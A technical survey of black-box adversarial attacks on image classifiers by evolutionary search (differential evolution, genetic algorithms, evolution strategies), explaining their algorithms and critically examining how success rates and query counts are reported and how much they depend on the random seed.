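# Black-box adversarial attacks by evolutionary search, and how far their results depend on the random seed

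## Adversarial examples, query access and the measures of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier labelled correctly until someone changed it slightly to cause an error. For example, adding faint noise to a picture of a horse can make the classifier label it a cat, while a person still sees the same horse. Attackers could use such inputs against malware scanners or road-sign recognition, and developers use them to test how robust their own models are.

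Evolutionary attacks find adversarial examples by variation and selection. The attacker sends many randomly changed copies of an image to the classifier, keeps the ones that bring it closest to a mistake, changes those again, and repeats the process. The attacker needs only the classifier's answers. Because the changes are random, the outcome depends partly on luck. Two runs of the same attack on the same images can succeed on different images and use different numbers of queries, even if they differ only in the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Measuring how much of a published result comes from luck first requires exact definitions of an attack, its success and its query use.

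### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score f(x, k) for each class k. Its label for x is the class with the highest score. For images, x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 3,072. For photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528.

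An attack adds a perturbation δ to an image x. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines x + δ as an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than the true class y, the size of δ is at most a fixed limit ε, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image.

"Size" can mean several things. The L0 norm counts the entries that changed. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) the three values are 2, 0.5 and 0.4. An L0 limit therefore allows a few drastic changes, and an L∞ limit allows a faint change everywhere. (One pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, so an L0 figure needs a note on whether it counts pixels or entries.)

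The choice of norm matters because an attack's success rate under an L∞ limit is a poor guide to its success rate under an L2 limit, and vice versa. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues use limits of 0.05 for L∞ and 5 for L2. Changing every entry by the full 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 19, nearly four times the L2 limit. A perturbation with an L2 length of 5, spread evenly over the image, changes each entry by only 0.013.

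An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label t, which is harder. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) prefer targeted attacks for ImageNet, because it has many near-identical classes and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. For a defender, robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder claim, because it means that an attacker cannot produce any wrong label.

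### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of the error with respect to the image, which gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the error fastest. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the perturbation limit, and repeats. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the score of each class. A label-only attacker (also called decision-based or hard-label) sees only the predicted class. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, also counts transfer attacks as black-box. These build the perturbation on a substitute model, without querying the target, and succeed only if it also fools the target.

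The kind of access an attacker can realistically get depends on the target. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. US voting-system guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks, so a white-box attacker is plausible there. White-box access is less plausible for a commercial image service. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned its top labels with their probabilities and charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. They tried to remove the three original top labels from the list and succeeded for 84% of 50 images. The successful attacks took 314 queries on average, which cost about 47 cents per image. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) puts the cost of some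 competing attacks at up to $150 per image.

Even a tester who has the model's weights may have reason to distrust its gradients. In gradient masking, a model has adversarial examples, but its gradients are useless for building them. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this. It may contain steps that have no derivative or are numerically unstable. It may use randomness at test time, so that a single gradient sample is misleading. Or it may run such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh partly.

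Masking can also occur in a model with no deliberate defence. In the ballot study, numerical instability after ordinary training produced gradients of exactly zero, and standard white-box attacks failed even with no limit on the perturbation. These failures cannot reflect robustness, because an attacker with no limit could paste in a filled bubble. Mahmood and colleagues kept using gradients but changed the loss function to avoid the problem.

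A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a common sign that the gradient attack has gone wrong, because the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that passes images through a learned compressor. It held up against gradients computed through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues give a starker example. They took handwritten-digit classifiers trained against L∞ perturbations and attacked them with an L2 limit of 2.5. PGD left 69.2% of the images correctly classified with one random start and 36.0% with a hundred. Their Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores, left 2.4% in a single run.

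Two other score-based attacks in the same experiment, SimBA and SignHunter, left 75.8% and 94.9%. A gradient-free attack can therefore fail simply because it is weak, and such a failure is not evidence about masking. This matters for *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which uses a gradient-free method called SPSA to check for masking. SPSA did worse than PGD on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the other models do not mask their gradients. That conclusion seems a bit hasty. SPSA estimates the gradient from small differences in the output, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that masking can defeat black-box attacks of that type too.

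### The attack as an optimisation problem

A score-based attack needs a number that says how close the classifier is to a mistake. Call it the loss L. The attack is then a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The most common choice is the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the best score among the others:

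L(x′) = f(x′, y) − max f(x′, k) over all k ≠ y.

The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues set negative values to zero, because the attack has already succeeded by then. For a targeted attack, they subtract the score of the target class t from the highest score among the other classes.

Suppose a classifier with three classes is given an image of a horse. The table gives made-up classifier scores for the original image and two perturbed versions.

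| Input | Horse (true) | Cat | Dog | Margin loss | −ln of true-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Perturbation A | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Perturbation B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.73 |

The margin starts at 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Perturbation A lowers it to 0.17. The label is still "horse", so a label-only attacker would see no difference, but a score-based attacker knows that A moves in a useful direction. Perturbation B lowers the margin to −0.02 and changes the label to "cat". B is an adversarial example if it is within the limit.

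The last column shows another common loss, the negative logarithm of the true-class score, which the attacker tries to make large. This loss is higher for A than for B because A lowers the "horse" score further, but only B fools the classifier. *MoCo-EA* (2026), an evolutionary attack that ranks candidates by the true-class score, avoids this problem by placing any successful perturbation above any unsuccessful one.

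Some attacks also charge for size. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use

L(δ) = −log p(x + δ, y) − α‖δ‖²,

where p is the probability of the true class, the norm is L2, and α sets the price of a larger perturbation. Anyone who wants to reuse the formula should know two things. They describe the task as minimisation, but their algorithm keeps changes that raise L and their tables treat higher values as better. And the values in those tables fit a penalty on the plain norm, not on its square.

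The success rate of Zarzecki and Arabas's genetic algorithm depended heavily on α, the weight of the penalty on perturbation size. With ε at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the algorithm fooled the classifier on 25% of the images at α = 0, 61% at 0.1, 82% at 1, 52% at 10 and 34% at 100. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty, which one might expect to make fooling harder, pulls the population towards perturbations that cross the boundary and stay small. That may be right, but at α = 0 every recorded success on CIFAR-10 has a count of exactly 1.0, as if the search achieved nothing after its first step, so the unpenalised version may not have worked as intended. Either way, the success rates of two attacks with the same algorithm and the same ε can differ by a factor of three because of the loss.

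With labels alone the attacker can compute neither loss, and needs a fitness built on something else, usually the distance to the original image.

### The evolutionary loop and the seed

Groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described adversarial examples for modern classifiers in 2013, and both used gradients to find them. In 2017, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues introduced ZOO, which estimated the gradient by changing one input entry at a time. Li and colleagues note that a full estimate takes 2d queries, where d is the number of input entries, or about 300,000 queries for an ImageNet photograph. The first evolutionary attacks were the one-pixel attack of 2017, which used differential evolution, and GenAttack of 2018, which used a genetic algorithm. Also in 2018, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used an evolution strategy to estimate gradients, which needed two to three orders of magnitude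 fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel differences.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of the field, give the general loop behind such attacks. Applied to one image, it goes roughly like this:

1. Draw an initial population of N perturbations at random, all within the limit ε.
2. Query the classifier on each one and compute its fitness, for example the margin loss with its sign reversed.
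3. Stop if one of them fools the classifier or if the queries have run out.
4. Select parents, with better odds for fitter candidates.
5. Make children by crossover: each entry of the child comes from one parent or the other.
6. Mutate the children by changing some entries at random, then clip them back inside the limit.
7. Choose which candidates survive into the next generation, and go back to step 2.

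Some methods leave out crossover, and others replace the population with a probability distribution from which they draw candidates. *MoCo-EA* uses elitism, meaning the best few candidates always survive, so the best fitness never gets worse. None of the steps requires a derivative.

Each generation takes about N queries, where N is the number of candidates in the population. Zarzecki and Arabas allow 500 candidates and 500 iterations, so an attack on one image can take up to 250,000 queries. The usual limit in the literature is 10,000, which would allow 20 generations with the same population.

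The search uses random numbers to create the initial population, choose parents, and carry out crossover and mutation. These numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that turns one number into the next in a way that looks random. The seed is the number the generator starts from, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. A toy generator might multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Seed 1 then gives 8, 11, 10, 5, and seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6. If the attack converts numbers above 7 to +ε and the rest to −ε, the first perturbation is (+, +, +, −) under seed 1 and (+, −, −, −) under seed 2. The two searches therefore start from different places, get different outputs from the classifier, and select different parents.

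### Success, robust accuracy and queries

A run is one execution of the attack over the whole test set with one seed. Attackers normally skip images that the classifier already gets wrong. The success rate is the share of the remaining images that the run turns into adversarial examples, and the failure rate is the share that it does not. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images, including those skipped, that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

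Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 images, and an attack run makes it misclassify 720 of those 900. The attack's success rate is 80%, its failure rate is 20%, and the classifier's robust accuracy is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. In general, robust accuracy equals the original accuracy times the attack's failure rate. Robust accuracy measured with a real attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack, or the same attack with another seed, might also succeed on some of the remaining 180 images.

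The per-image success probability is the chance, over seeds, that the attack succeeds on a given image within its query budget. If this probability is 0.3, the attack will succeed with about three seeds in ten, but a single run records only a success or a failure. A restart is a new attempt on the same image with new random numbers. If a paper counts an image as a success when any restart succeeds, the rate it reports is not the success rate of a single run.

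Papers also define success differently. *Back in Black* (2021) sorts black-box attacks by whether their definition of success requires a wrong label, a result within a fixed number of queries, and a perturbation within ε. Some papers drop one of these conditions. An attack that must meet all three will look worse than one with unlimited queries, even if the first attack is better.

Perturbation size is a meaningful result only if the attack is designed to minimize it. Square Attack keeps its perturbations at the allowed limit nearly all the time, so their size doesn't measure the attack's quality. Zarzecki and Arabas report the perturbation's L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. This is the root-mean-square change per entry, which can be compared between images of different resolutions.

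The query count is the number of times an attack queries the classifier about one image before it succeeds. The query budget is the maximum number of queries allowed per image. Li and colleagues set the budget at 2,000 because they thought 10,000 unrealistic. Papers usually average the query count over successful attacks only, and this average is easy to misread because it excludes the queries made in failed attacks.

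Averaging queries over successes alone can make a weaker attack look better. For example, with ten images and a budget of 1,000 queries for each, attack A might fool six easy images with 100 queries each and four hard ones with 600 each, a mean of 300. Attack B might need 150 queries for each easy image and fail on all the hard ones. B's mean over successes is 150, half of A's, although B does worse on every image. If each failure counts as the full 1,000 queries, B's mean is 490 and A's is still 300.

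The same thing happens with real attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with SimBA under an L2 limit on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier. SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. SimBA averaged fewer queries over its successes, 651 against 1,100 for Square Attack. But on the images where both of them and a third attack succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

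Zarzecki and Arabas call an optimiser named INFO "query-efficient", citing figures such as an average of 1.0 to the first success, against 11.9 for the genetic algorithm (α = 1, ε = 0.1, CIFAR-10). They describe the figure as a number of queries, but it looks like a count of iterations, since each step has 500 candidates. INFO succeeded on 23% of the images in that setting and the genetic algorithm on 82%. INFO's average is probably low because it succeeded only on images where the first attempt works.

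There are several ways to repair the average, but none is perfect. Restricting it to images that every attack fools makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the hard images, and adding a weak attack to the comparison changes the result. Counting each failure at the full query budget keeps all the images in, but the result then depends on the budget, because a failure counts for five times as many queries at 10,000 as at 2,000. Li and colleagues report this figure next to the usual one, which they think gives a "false sense" of weak attacks. It reverses the order of one pair of attacks on ResNet50, where Bandits-TD averages fewer queries than their own PPBA on successes (409 against 427) but more on all images (648 against 481). A supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also includes failures this way, counting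 each as 10,000 queries.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) compares the mean number of queries at equal success rates, so an attack gains no advantage by giving up early. It also plots the success rate against the number of queries spent, as do Li and colleagues. Plotting this curve requires no rule for counting the queries of failed attacks, and a reader with a budget of 500 queries can see what share of the images each attack fooled within that budget.

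## Attacks by genetic algorithm and differential evolution

The evolutionary loop does not specify how to encode a perturbation as a list of numbers or how to make new candidates from old ones. Differential evolution makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones, while a genetic algorithm mixes two parents and adds noise. Both methods draw random numbers at several points, which are marked in the steps below.

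### One generation of differential evolution

Storn and Price published differential evolution in 1997. It keeps a population of candidates, each a list of D numbers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, describe a full generation, which runs as follows for each candidate z in the population:

1. Pick three different candidates a, b and c from the population. (Random.)
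2. Compute the mutant v = a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed scale factor. (Not random.)
3. Cross the mutant with z, the parent. For each of the D positions, draw a number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than the crossover rate R, take the mutant's entry, and otherwise keep the parent's. One position, also drawn at random, always comes from the mutant. (Random.)
4. Query the classifier on the result and replace the parent if the new candidate is fitter. (Not random.)

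The step size adjusts automatically. Early on, the candidates lie far apart, so b − c is large and the mutants land in new regions. As the population converges on a good region, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

The best-known use of this method is the one-pixel attack, described in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). Each candidate is five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The attack may change only that pixel, but by any amount. For CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues drew the starting coordinates uniformly from 1 to 32 and the starting colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. They used 400 candidates, F = 0.5, no crossover and at most 100 generations. The fitness was the probability of the target class.

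Here is one mutation with made-up candidates:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| b | 14 | 8 | 120 | 90 | 250 |
| c | 6 | 12 | 60 | 130 | 210 |
| b − c | 8 | −4 | 60 | −40 | 40 |
| a + 0.5(b − c) | 14 | 18 | 230 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose the mutant changes the pixel at column 14, row 18 to bright red, while its parent changes the pixel at column 3, row 27 to grey. If the classifier gives the target class "dog" a probability of 0.08 for the parent and 0.12 for the mutant, the mutant replaces the parent. Without crossover, the mutant inherits nothing from that parent.

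If the generator had picked b and c in the opposite order, the mutant would have been (6, 22, 170, 70, 10), a darker pixel in another part of the picture. An attack with these settings draws 2,000 random numbers for its first population and 1,200 random indices in each later generation.

### What the one-pixel success rates count

Su and colleagues moved 67.97% of their CIFAR-10 images to at least one other class by changing one pixel, averaged over three networks. On ImageNet they moved 16.04%. These results are historical, and the ImageNet target, AlexNet, labelled only 57.3% of the unmodified images correctly. The rates also don't match the definition of a success rate given earlier.

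Su and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images per network, running nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class. They counted an image as a success if any of the nine worked. Single targeted attacks worked 16% to 23% of the time, and 19.8% of the time on the AllConv network. If the nine attempts were independent, at least one would work on 86% of the images for AllConv. The actual figure was 68.7%, so the successes must cluster on the easier images.

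The images came from a Kaggle competition's version of the test set, which includes rotated and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. Su and colleagues also attacked images that the network already misclassified, treating the network's label as the true one.

When Su and colleagues switched to the original CIFAR-10 test set and attacked only correctly classified images, one direct untargeted attack per image succeeded on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images for the three networks. Counting any success out of nine targeted attacks gave almost the same rates (22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%), so the nine attempts explain little of the high Kaggle rates. The difference in images probably explains most of the drop, though they also retrained the networks and changed the stopping rule.

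The ImageNet figure comes from a direct untargeted attack on 105 images, so it represents about 17 successful attacks. The search had the same query budget as on CIFAR-10, although the images had 50 times as many pixels.

Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours, which fooled 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the Kaggle images on the three networks, against 68.7%, 71.7% and 63.5% for differential evolution. On the first two networks, random changes succeeded more than half as often as differential evolution. The size of evolution's advantage is hard to judge, because they describe 100 random attempts per image but also state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If the random search had only 100 attempts, a good part of the gap could be due to its smaller budget.

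In *Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks*, Clare, Marques and Correia (2024) compared differential evolution, a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES (an evolution strategy) with a random attack on CIFAR-10. They see potential in all three evolutionary algorithms. Besides success rates and query counts, they measured how many different adversarial pixels each algorithm found per image and how much of the search space it covered. These measures help explain how much a run depends on luck, since a search may easily miss the only adversarial pixel among 1,024, but nearly every run should find one if there are fifty.

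An ordinary differential evolution run is poor at finding all the vulnerable pixels because its population tends to gather around one of them. Zhao and colleagues designed VrdAttack to prevent this through fitness sharing, which lowers a candidate's fitness when its pixel is close to those of other candidates. One run can then return many separate pixels, each of which fools the classifier on its own. Zhao and colleagues use these pixels to map the parts of an image to which a network is most sensitive, including the background.

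### GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, took the opposite approach to the one-pixel attack and changed the whole image slightly. Each candidate is a complete image within an L∞ limit ε of the original. The attack is targeted, and its fitness compares the score of the target class t with the total score of all the others:

F(x′) = log f(x′, t) − log Σ f(x′, k), summed over all k ≠ t.

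This is the log-odds of the target class: zero when its probability is 50% and negative below that. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make six candidates by adding a number between −ε and ε to every entry of the image. (Random.)
2. Query the classifier on each candidate and compute the fitness. Stop if the fittest has label t. (Not random.)
3. Copy the fittest candidate into the next generation unchanged. (Not random.)
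4. For each of the other five places, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to exp(F/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that sets how strongly selection favours the fittest. (Random.)
5. Make a child by taking each entry from the first parent with probability p and from the second otherwise. (Random.)
6. Mutate each entry of the child with probability ρ, by adding a number between −αε and αε. Clip the result back inside the limit and return to step 2. (Random, both in which entries change and by how much.)

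For example, suppose there are only three candidates, with target-class probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%. At τ = 1, their chances of selection are 11%, 29% and 60%. A lower temperature would favour the third candidate even more.

The published formula for p in step 5 divides the first parent's fitness by the sum of the two parents' fitnesses, which works only if fitness is positive. In this attack, fitness is negative until the target class reaches a probability of 50%. For parents at 10% and 2%, the fitnesses are −2.20 and −3.89, so the child gets only 36% of its entries from the better parent. Using the selection probabilities from step 4 instead would give 84%, which is presumably closer to what Alzantot and colleagues intended. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper should check this step against the released code.

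On CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.05 and α at 1, so that a mutation changes about 154 of the 3,072 entries. On ImageNet they let both values fall when the search got stuck:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ).

Here n goes up by one whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 consecutive steps. Mutations start out large and frequent, then become smaller and rarer as n grows. Because n depends on each run's progress, runs with different seeds can also end up with different mutation rates.

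They made a second change for ImageNet, evolving a smaller noise image and stretching it to full size, so that each number controls several neighbouring pixels. With both changes, the median number of queries fell from 97,493 to 11,081.

A population of six is tiny for a genetic algorithm. Alzantot and colleagues chose it after trying several sizes on 20 images, as a compromise between the number of generations and the number of queries.

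With ε = 0.05, GenAttack reached the target class for 96.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a median of 804 queries per success. ZOO, a 2017 attack that estimates gradients, reached 93.3% with a median of about 2.06 million queries. GenAttack also succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images tested, compared with 18% for ZOO. These gaps are too large for the choice of random seed to plausibly explain.

GenAttack has a much smaller advantage over Ilyas and colleagues' evolution strategy, needing a median of 11,081 queries on ImageNet compared with 14,737. Alzantot and colleagues report no repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of this 25% reduction would remain with a different seed.

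They also drew one target class at random for each image, separately from the algorithm's own random choices. Some targets are much easier than others (Su and colleagues found it far easier to make a network classify a cat as a dog than as a car). If a program uses the same random number generator for the targets and the search, changing the seed changes both.

The classifier can be random too. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a defence that drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image, so the same input gets different scores each time. They averaged the fitness over 32 queries per candidate and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned the target label three times in a row. The attack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, at a looser limit of 0.15, but the median query count was 5,888 × 32, or about 188,000.

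### QuEry Attack

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) keeps GenAttack's basic loop but changes nearly every step. Its QuEry Attack is untargeted and minimises the margin loss plus the L2 norm of the perturbation.

The first population consists of 70 images covered in one-pixel-wide vertical stripes. Each stripe is randomly +ε or −ε in each colour channel. Lapid and colleagues took this pattern from Square Attack, whose developers found that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to it. GenAttack's starting noise, by contrast, is mostly below the allowed maximum.

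The algorithm chooses each parent by tournament selection, drawing 25 of the 70 candidates at random and taking the best one. Only the candidates' ranking matters, so fitness values can be negative. If the 25 are all different, the best candidate in the population has a 36% chance of being drawn for any given tournament, which it then wins.

Crossover flattens the two parents into lists, picks two random cut points and swaps everything between them. Mutation then picks a random square and, for each colour channel, adds +2ε or −2ε to the whole square before clipping. The square covers about 10% of the image at first and shrinks as the number of queries grows. Each pair of parents contributes one unmutated child and mutated versions of both children. The 69 candidates from 23 pairs, plus one surviving elite, form the next population of 70.

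Adding or subtracting 2ε and then clipping always leaves an entry at exactly +ε or −ε. If the stripes cover the whole image, every entry starts and remains at one of these two values, except where a pixel is close to black or white. All candidates then have nearly the same L2 length, so the length penalty in the fitness is nearly the same for all of them. Lapid and colleagues added the penalty to favour smaller perturbations, but their own operators seem to prevent it from having much effect.

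They compared the attack with Square Attack on 200 images per setting. The results for Inception-v3 on CIFAR-10 were:

| L∞ limit (out of 255) | QuEry Attack: success | QuEry Attack: median queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 1 | 89.5% | 5 |
| 18 | 100% | 2 | 92.5% | 17 |
| 12 | 97.5% | 20 | 94.5% | 77 |
| 6 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |

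A median of one query means that for at least half of the images, the first striped picture fooled the classifier before any evolution took place. At such loose limits, the results test the starting pattern, and only the bottom rows of the table provide much evidence about selection, crossover and mutation. At the tightest limit, QuEry Attack was quicker but fooled fewer images.

In Square Attack's column, the success rate falls as the limit rises, which looks odd because a larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Lapid and colleagues ran the attack through a software library, and either that version had trouble with these models or chance moved the rates by several points. Repeated runs would have helped to show which. The paper describes each value as the median of "200 runs", but these are 200 images, not 200 seeds.

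They also compared QuEry Attack with AdversarialPSO, an attack based on particle swarms. Technical problems kept them from running AdversarialPSO on all the models, so they copied its results from one model to the others. The copied results can't be used to compare the two attacks on those other models.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

Changing one pixel is often not enough to fool a classifier on ImageNet, and changing every pixel may be unnecessary. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) describes an attack in which the search sets the number of pixels to change. Each candidate is a list, of any length, of pixel positions and their new colours.

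To make a child, the algorithm picks one of three operations at random. It can add one or more random pixels with random colour noise, delete a pixel from the list, or change colours with the differential evolution formula (F = 0.8, crossover rate 0.9). It then pools parents and children and keeps the best 20, whereas ordinary differential evolution compares each child only with its own parent.

Bartlett and colleagues tested two versions. Pixel-SOO has a single objective, which is to lower the margin until the label changes and then raise the confidence of the wrong label. Pixel-MOO adds a second objective, which is to keep the number of changed pixels small.

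With two objectives, there is usually no single best candidate. One candidate "dominates" another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. An attack that changes 30 pixels and reaches a margin of −0.2 dominates one that changes 40 pixels and reaches −0.1. Neither dominates an attack that changes 10 pixels and leaves the margin at +0.05. Pixel-MOO keeps a set of candidates with different trade-offs between the objectives, and Bartlett and colleagues chose the successful attack that changed the fewest pixels from this set.

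Their design is more useful for studying luck than those of the earlier papers. They ran each algorithm ten times on each of 50 ImageNet images, with a new stored seed for every run of their own two methods. This gives a direct but rough estimate of the probability of success on each image. On VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, Pixel-SOO succeeded in all ten runs on every image. Pixel-MOO succeeded at least once on every image, but on 20% of them it failed in some runs, so its success on those images depended on the seed.

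The second objective reduced the number of changed pixels. On VGG16, the median count per image averaged 54 for Pixel-MOO and 67 for Pixel-SOO, out of 50,176 pixels. But Pixel-MOO needed 90 generations on average, compared with 32 for Pixel-SOO. Across five networks, Pixel-SOO had a significantly higher success rate on 6 to 17 of the 50 images, and Pixel-MOO on none. Bartlett and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent on the remaining images. That claim is too strong, because with ten runs each, their test cannot distinguish a success rate of 100% from one of 60%.

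They also report much better results than those of BMI-FGSM, an attack by Lin and colleagues that uses differential evolution to estimate the signs of the gradient. BMI-FGSM succeeded on only 11 of the 50 images and changed 8,872 pixels on average. The comparison is weak because they gave BMI-FGSM a population of 20 and a few hundred generations, although they say it needs hundreds of candidates and thousands of iterations. Its software also labelled an unmodified grey fox as a garbage truck, which suggests a problem in preparing the images. In addition, BMI-FGSM is not designed to limit the number of changed pixels.

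In a larger follow-up, *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) tested the same operators with five ways of choosing survivors. They ran each version ten times on 150 images and five networks, for a total of 37,500 runs of up to 600 generations each. The single-objective version, now called GADE, had the highest success rate and was the fastest. Of the four multi-objective versions, the one based on NSGA-II, a common method for sorting candidates by dominance, changed the fewest pixels. The one based on MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many weighted single-objective ones, nearly matched GADE's success rate but changed far more pixels than any other version.

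Many of the pixel changes in these attacks were unnecessary. Bartlett and colleagues took adversarial examples, picked changed pixels at random and moved their colours back towards the original in steps, as long as the label stayed wrong. For one picture of a Welsh springer spaniel, this reduced the number of changed pixels from 6,098 to 3 for the MOEA/D attack, from 28 to 3 for GADE and from 16 to 2 for NSGA-II. The number of pixels a search changes is therefore a poor estimate of how many changes are needed. Like the attacks, this procedure is random, and it took 4,893 seconds for the MOEA/D example.

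The success rates in both studies look high because Bartlett and colleagues set no fixed perturbation limit and kept only images that the network VGG19 classified correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. They excluded more confident predictions partly because these might be hard to change.

### Evolving images in a latent space

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, generated new images instead of starting from existing ones. They used a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic picture. Their generators also take a class label, so the same vector can produce a handwritten 3 or a 7. The evolutionary algorithm searches for latent vectors whose pictures the classifier misclassifies.

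A candidate is a vector of 100 numbers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or 80 for the objects in CIFAR-10. The algorithm draws the first population from a normal distribution, selects parents in random tournaments of three, applies two-point crossover and mutates with normally distributed noise. The better of two fitness functions was

f₂ = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| + 1 − p_k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities and p_k is the probability of the class that the generator was told to draw. It rewards pictures that leave the classifier torn between two classes and unlikely to pick the right one.

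Nesmachnow and Toutouh tested each parameter setting in 30 independent runs, chose among the settings with Friedman tests (which compare ranks), and then ran the search 30 times for each class. They report success rates of up to 35% on digits and 75% on objects.

These percentages are the share of images saved during the search that the classifier got wrong, which for digits was 523,273 out of 1.5 million. If a search generates 20,000 images, finds a vector that fools the classifier after 5,000, and spends the rest of its time on close variations that all fool it too, its success rate is 75%, but it may have found only one weakness. An ordinary attack on one test image would count the same search as a single success. Rates measured this way are therefore not comparable with the share of test images that GenAttack or QuEry Attack fools, although Nesmachnow and Toutouh compare theirs with a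 rate of over 60% from an attack that perturbs existing images.

The method also has no original image and no ε, so it must take the correct label from the instruction to the generator. If the generator is told to draw a 3 but draws one that looks like a 9, and the classifier labels it "9", the method counts a successful attack. A search that rewards disagreement between the instruction and the classifier's label tends to find such images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no test with human viewers.

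Their comparison with a restarting local search is more informative, because both methods used the same measure, fitness function and number of evaluations. The evolutionary algorithm produced 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified objects than the local search. (They give 22% and 27%, because they divide the difference by the evolutionary algorithm's total instead of the local search's.) The lead varied between classes, and for the digits 1 and 6 it was smaller than the interquartile range of the results, the spread of the middle half of the runs. For those digits, a single run of each method could easily have ranked the two in the wrong order.

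## Attacks by evolution strategy and one-candidate random search

An evolution strategy draws new candidates from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian centred on one perturbation, whereas genetic algorithms and differential evolution build them from old candidates. The strategy then moves or reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that did best. In the simplest version, one parent produces one child at each step.

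### One parent, one child

The (1+1) evolution strategy, or (1+1)-ES, goes back to the 1960s. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, use the following version:

1. Start with the parent m = 0 and a step size σ = 1.
2. Make a child m′ = m + σX, where X is a list of random numbers. (Random.)
3. Query the classifier on the child. If its loss is no higher than the parent's, the child becomes the parent and σ doubles. (Not random.)
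4. Otherwise, discard the child and divide σ by the fourth root of 2, about 1.19. Return to step 2. (Not random.)

Four failures undo the effect of one success on the step size, so it stays the same when one child in five succeeds. It grows if more succeed and shrinks if fewer do.

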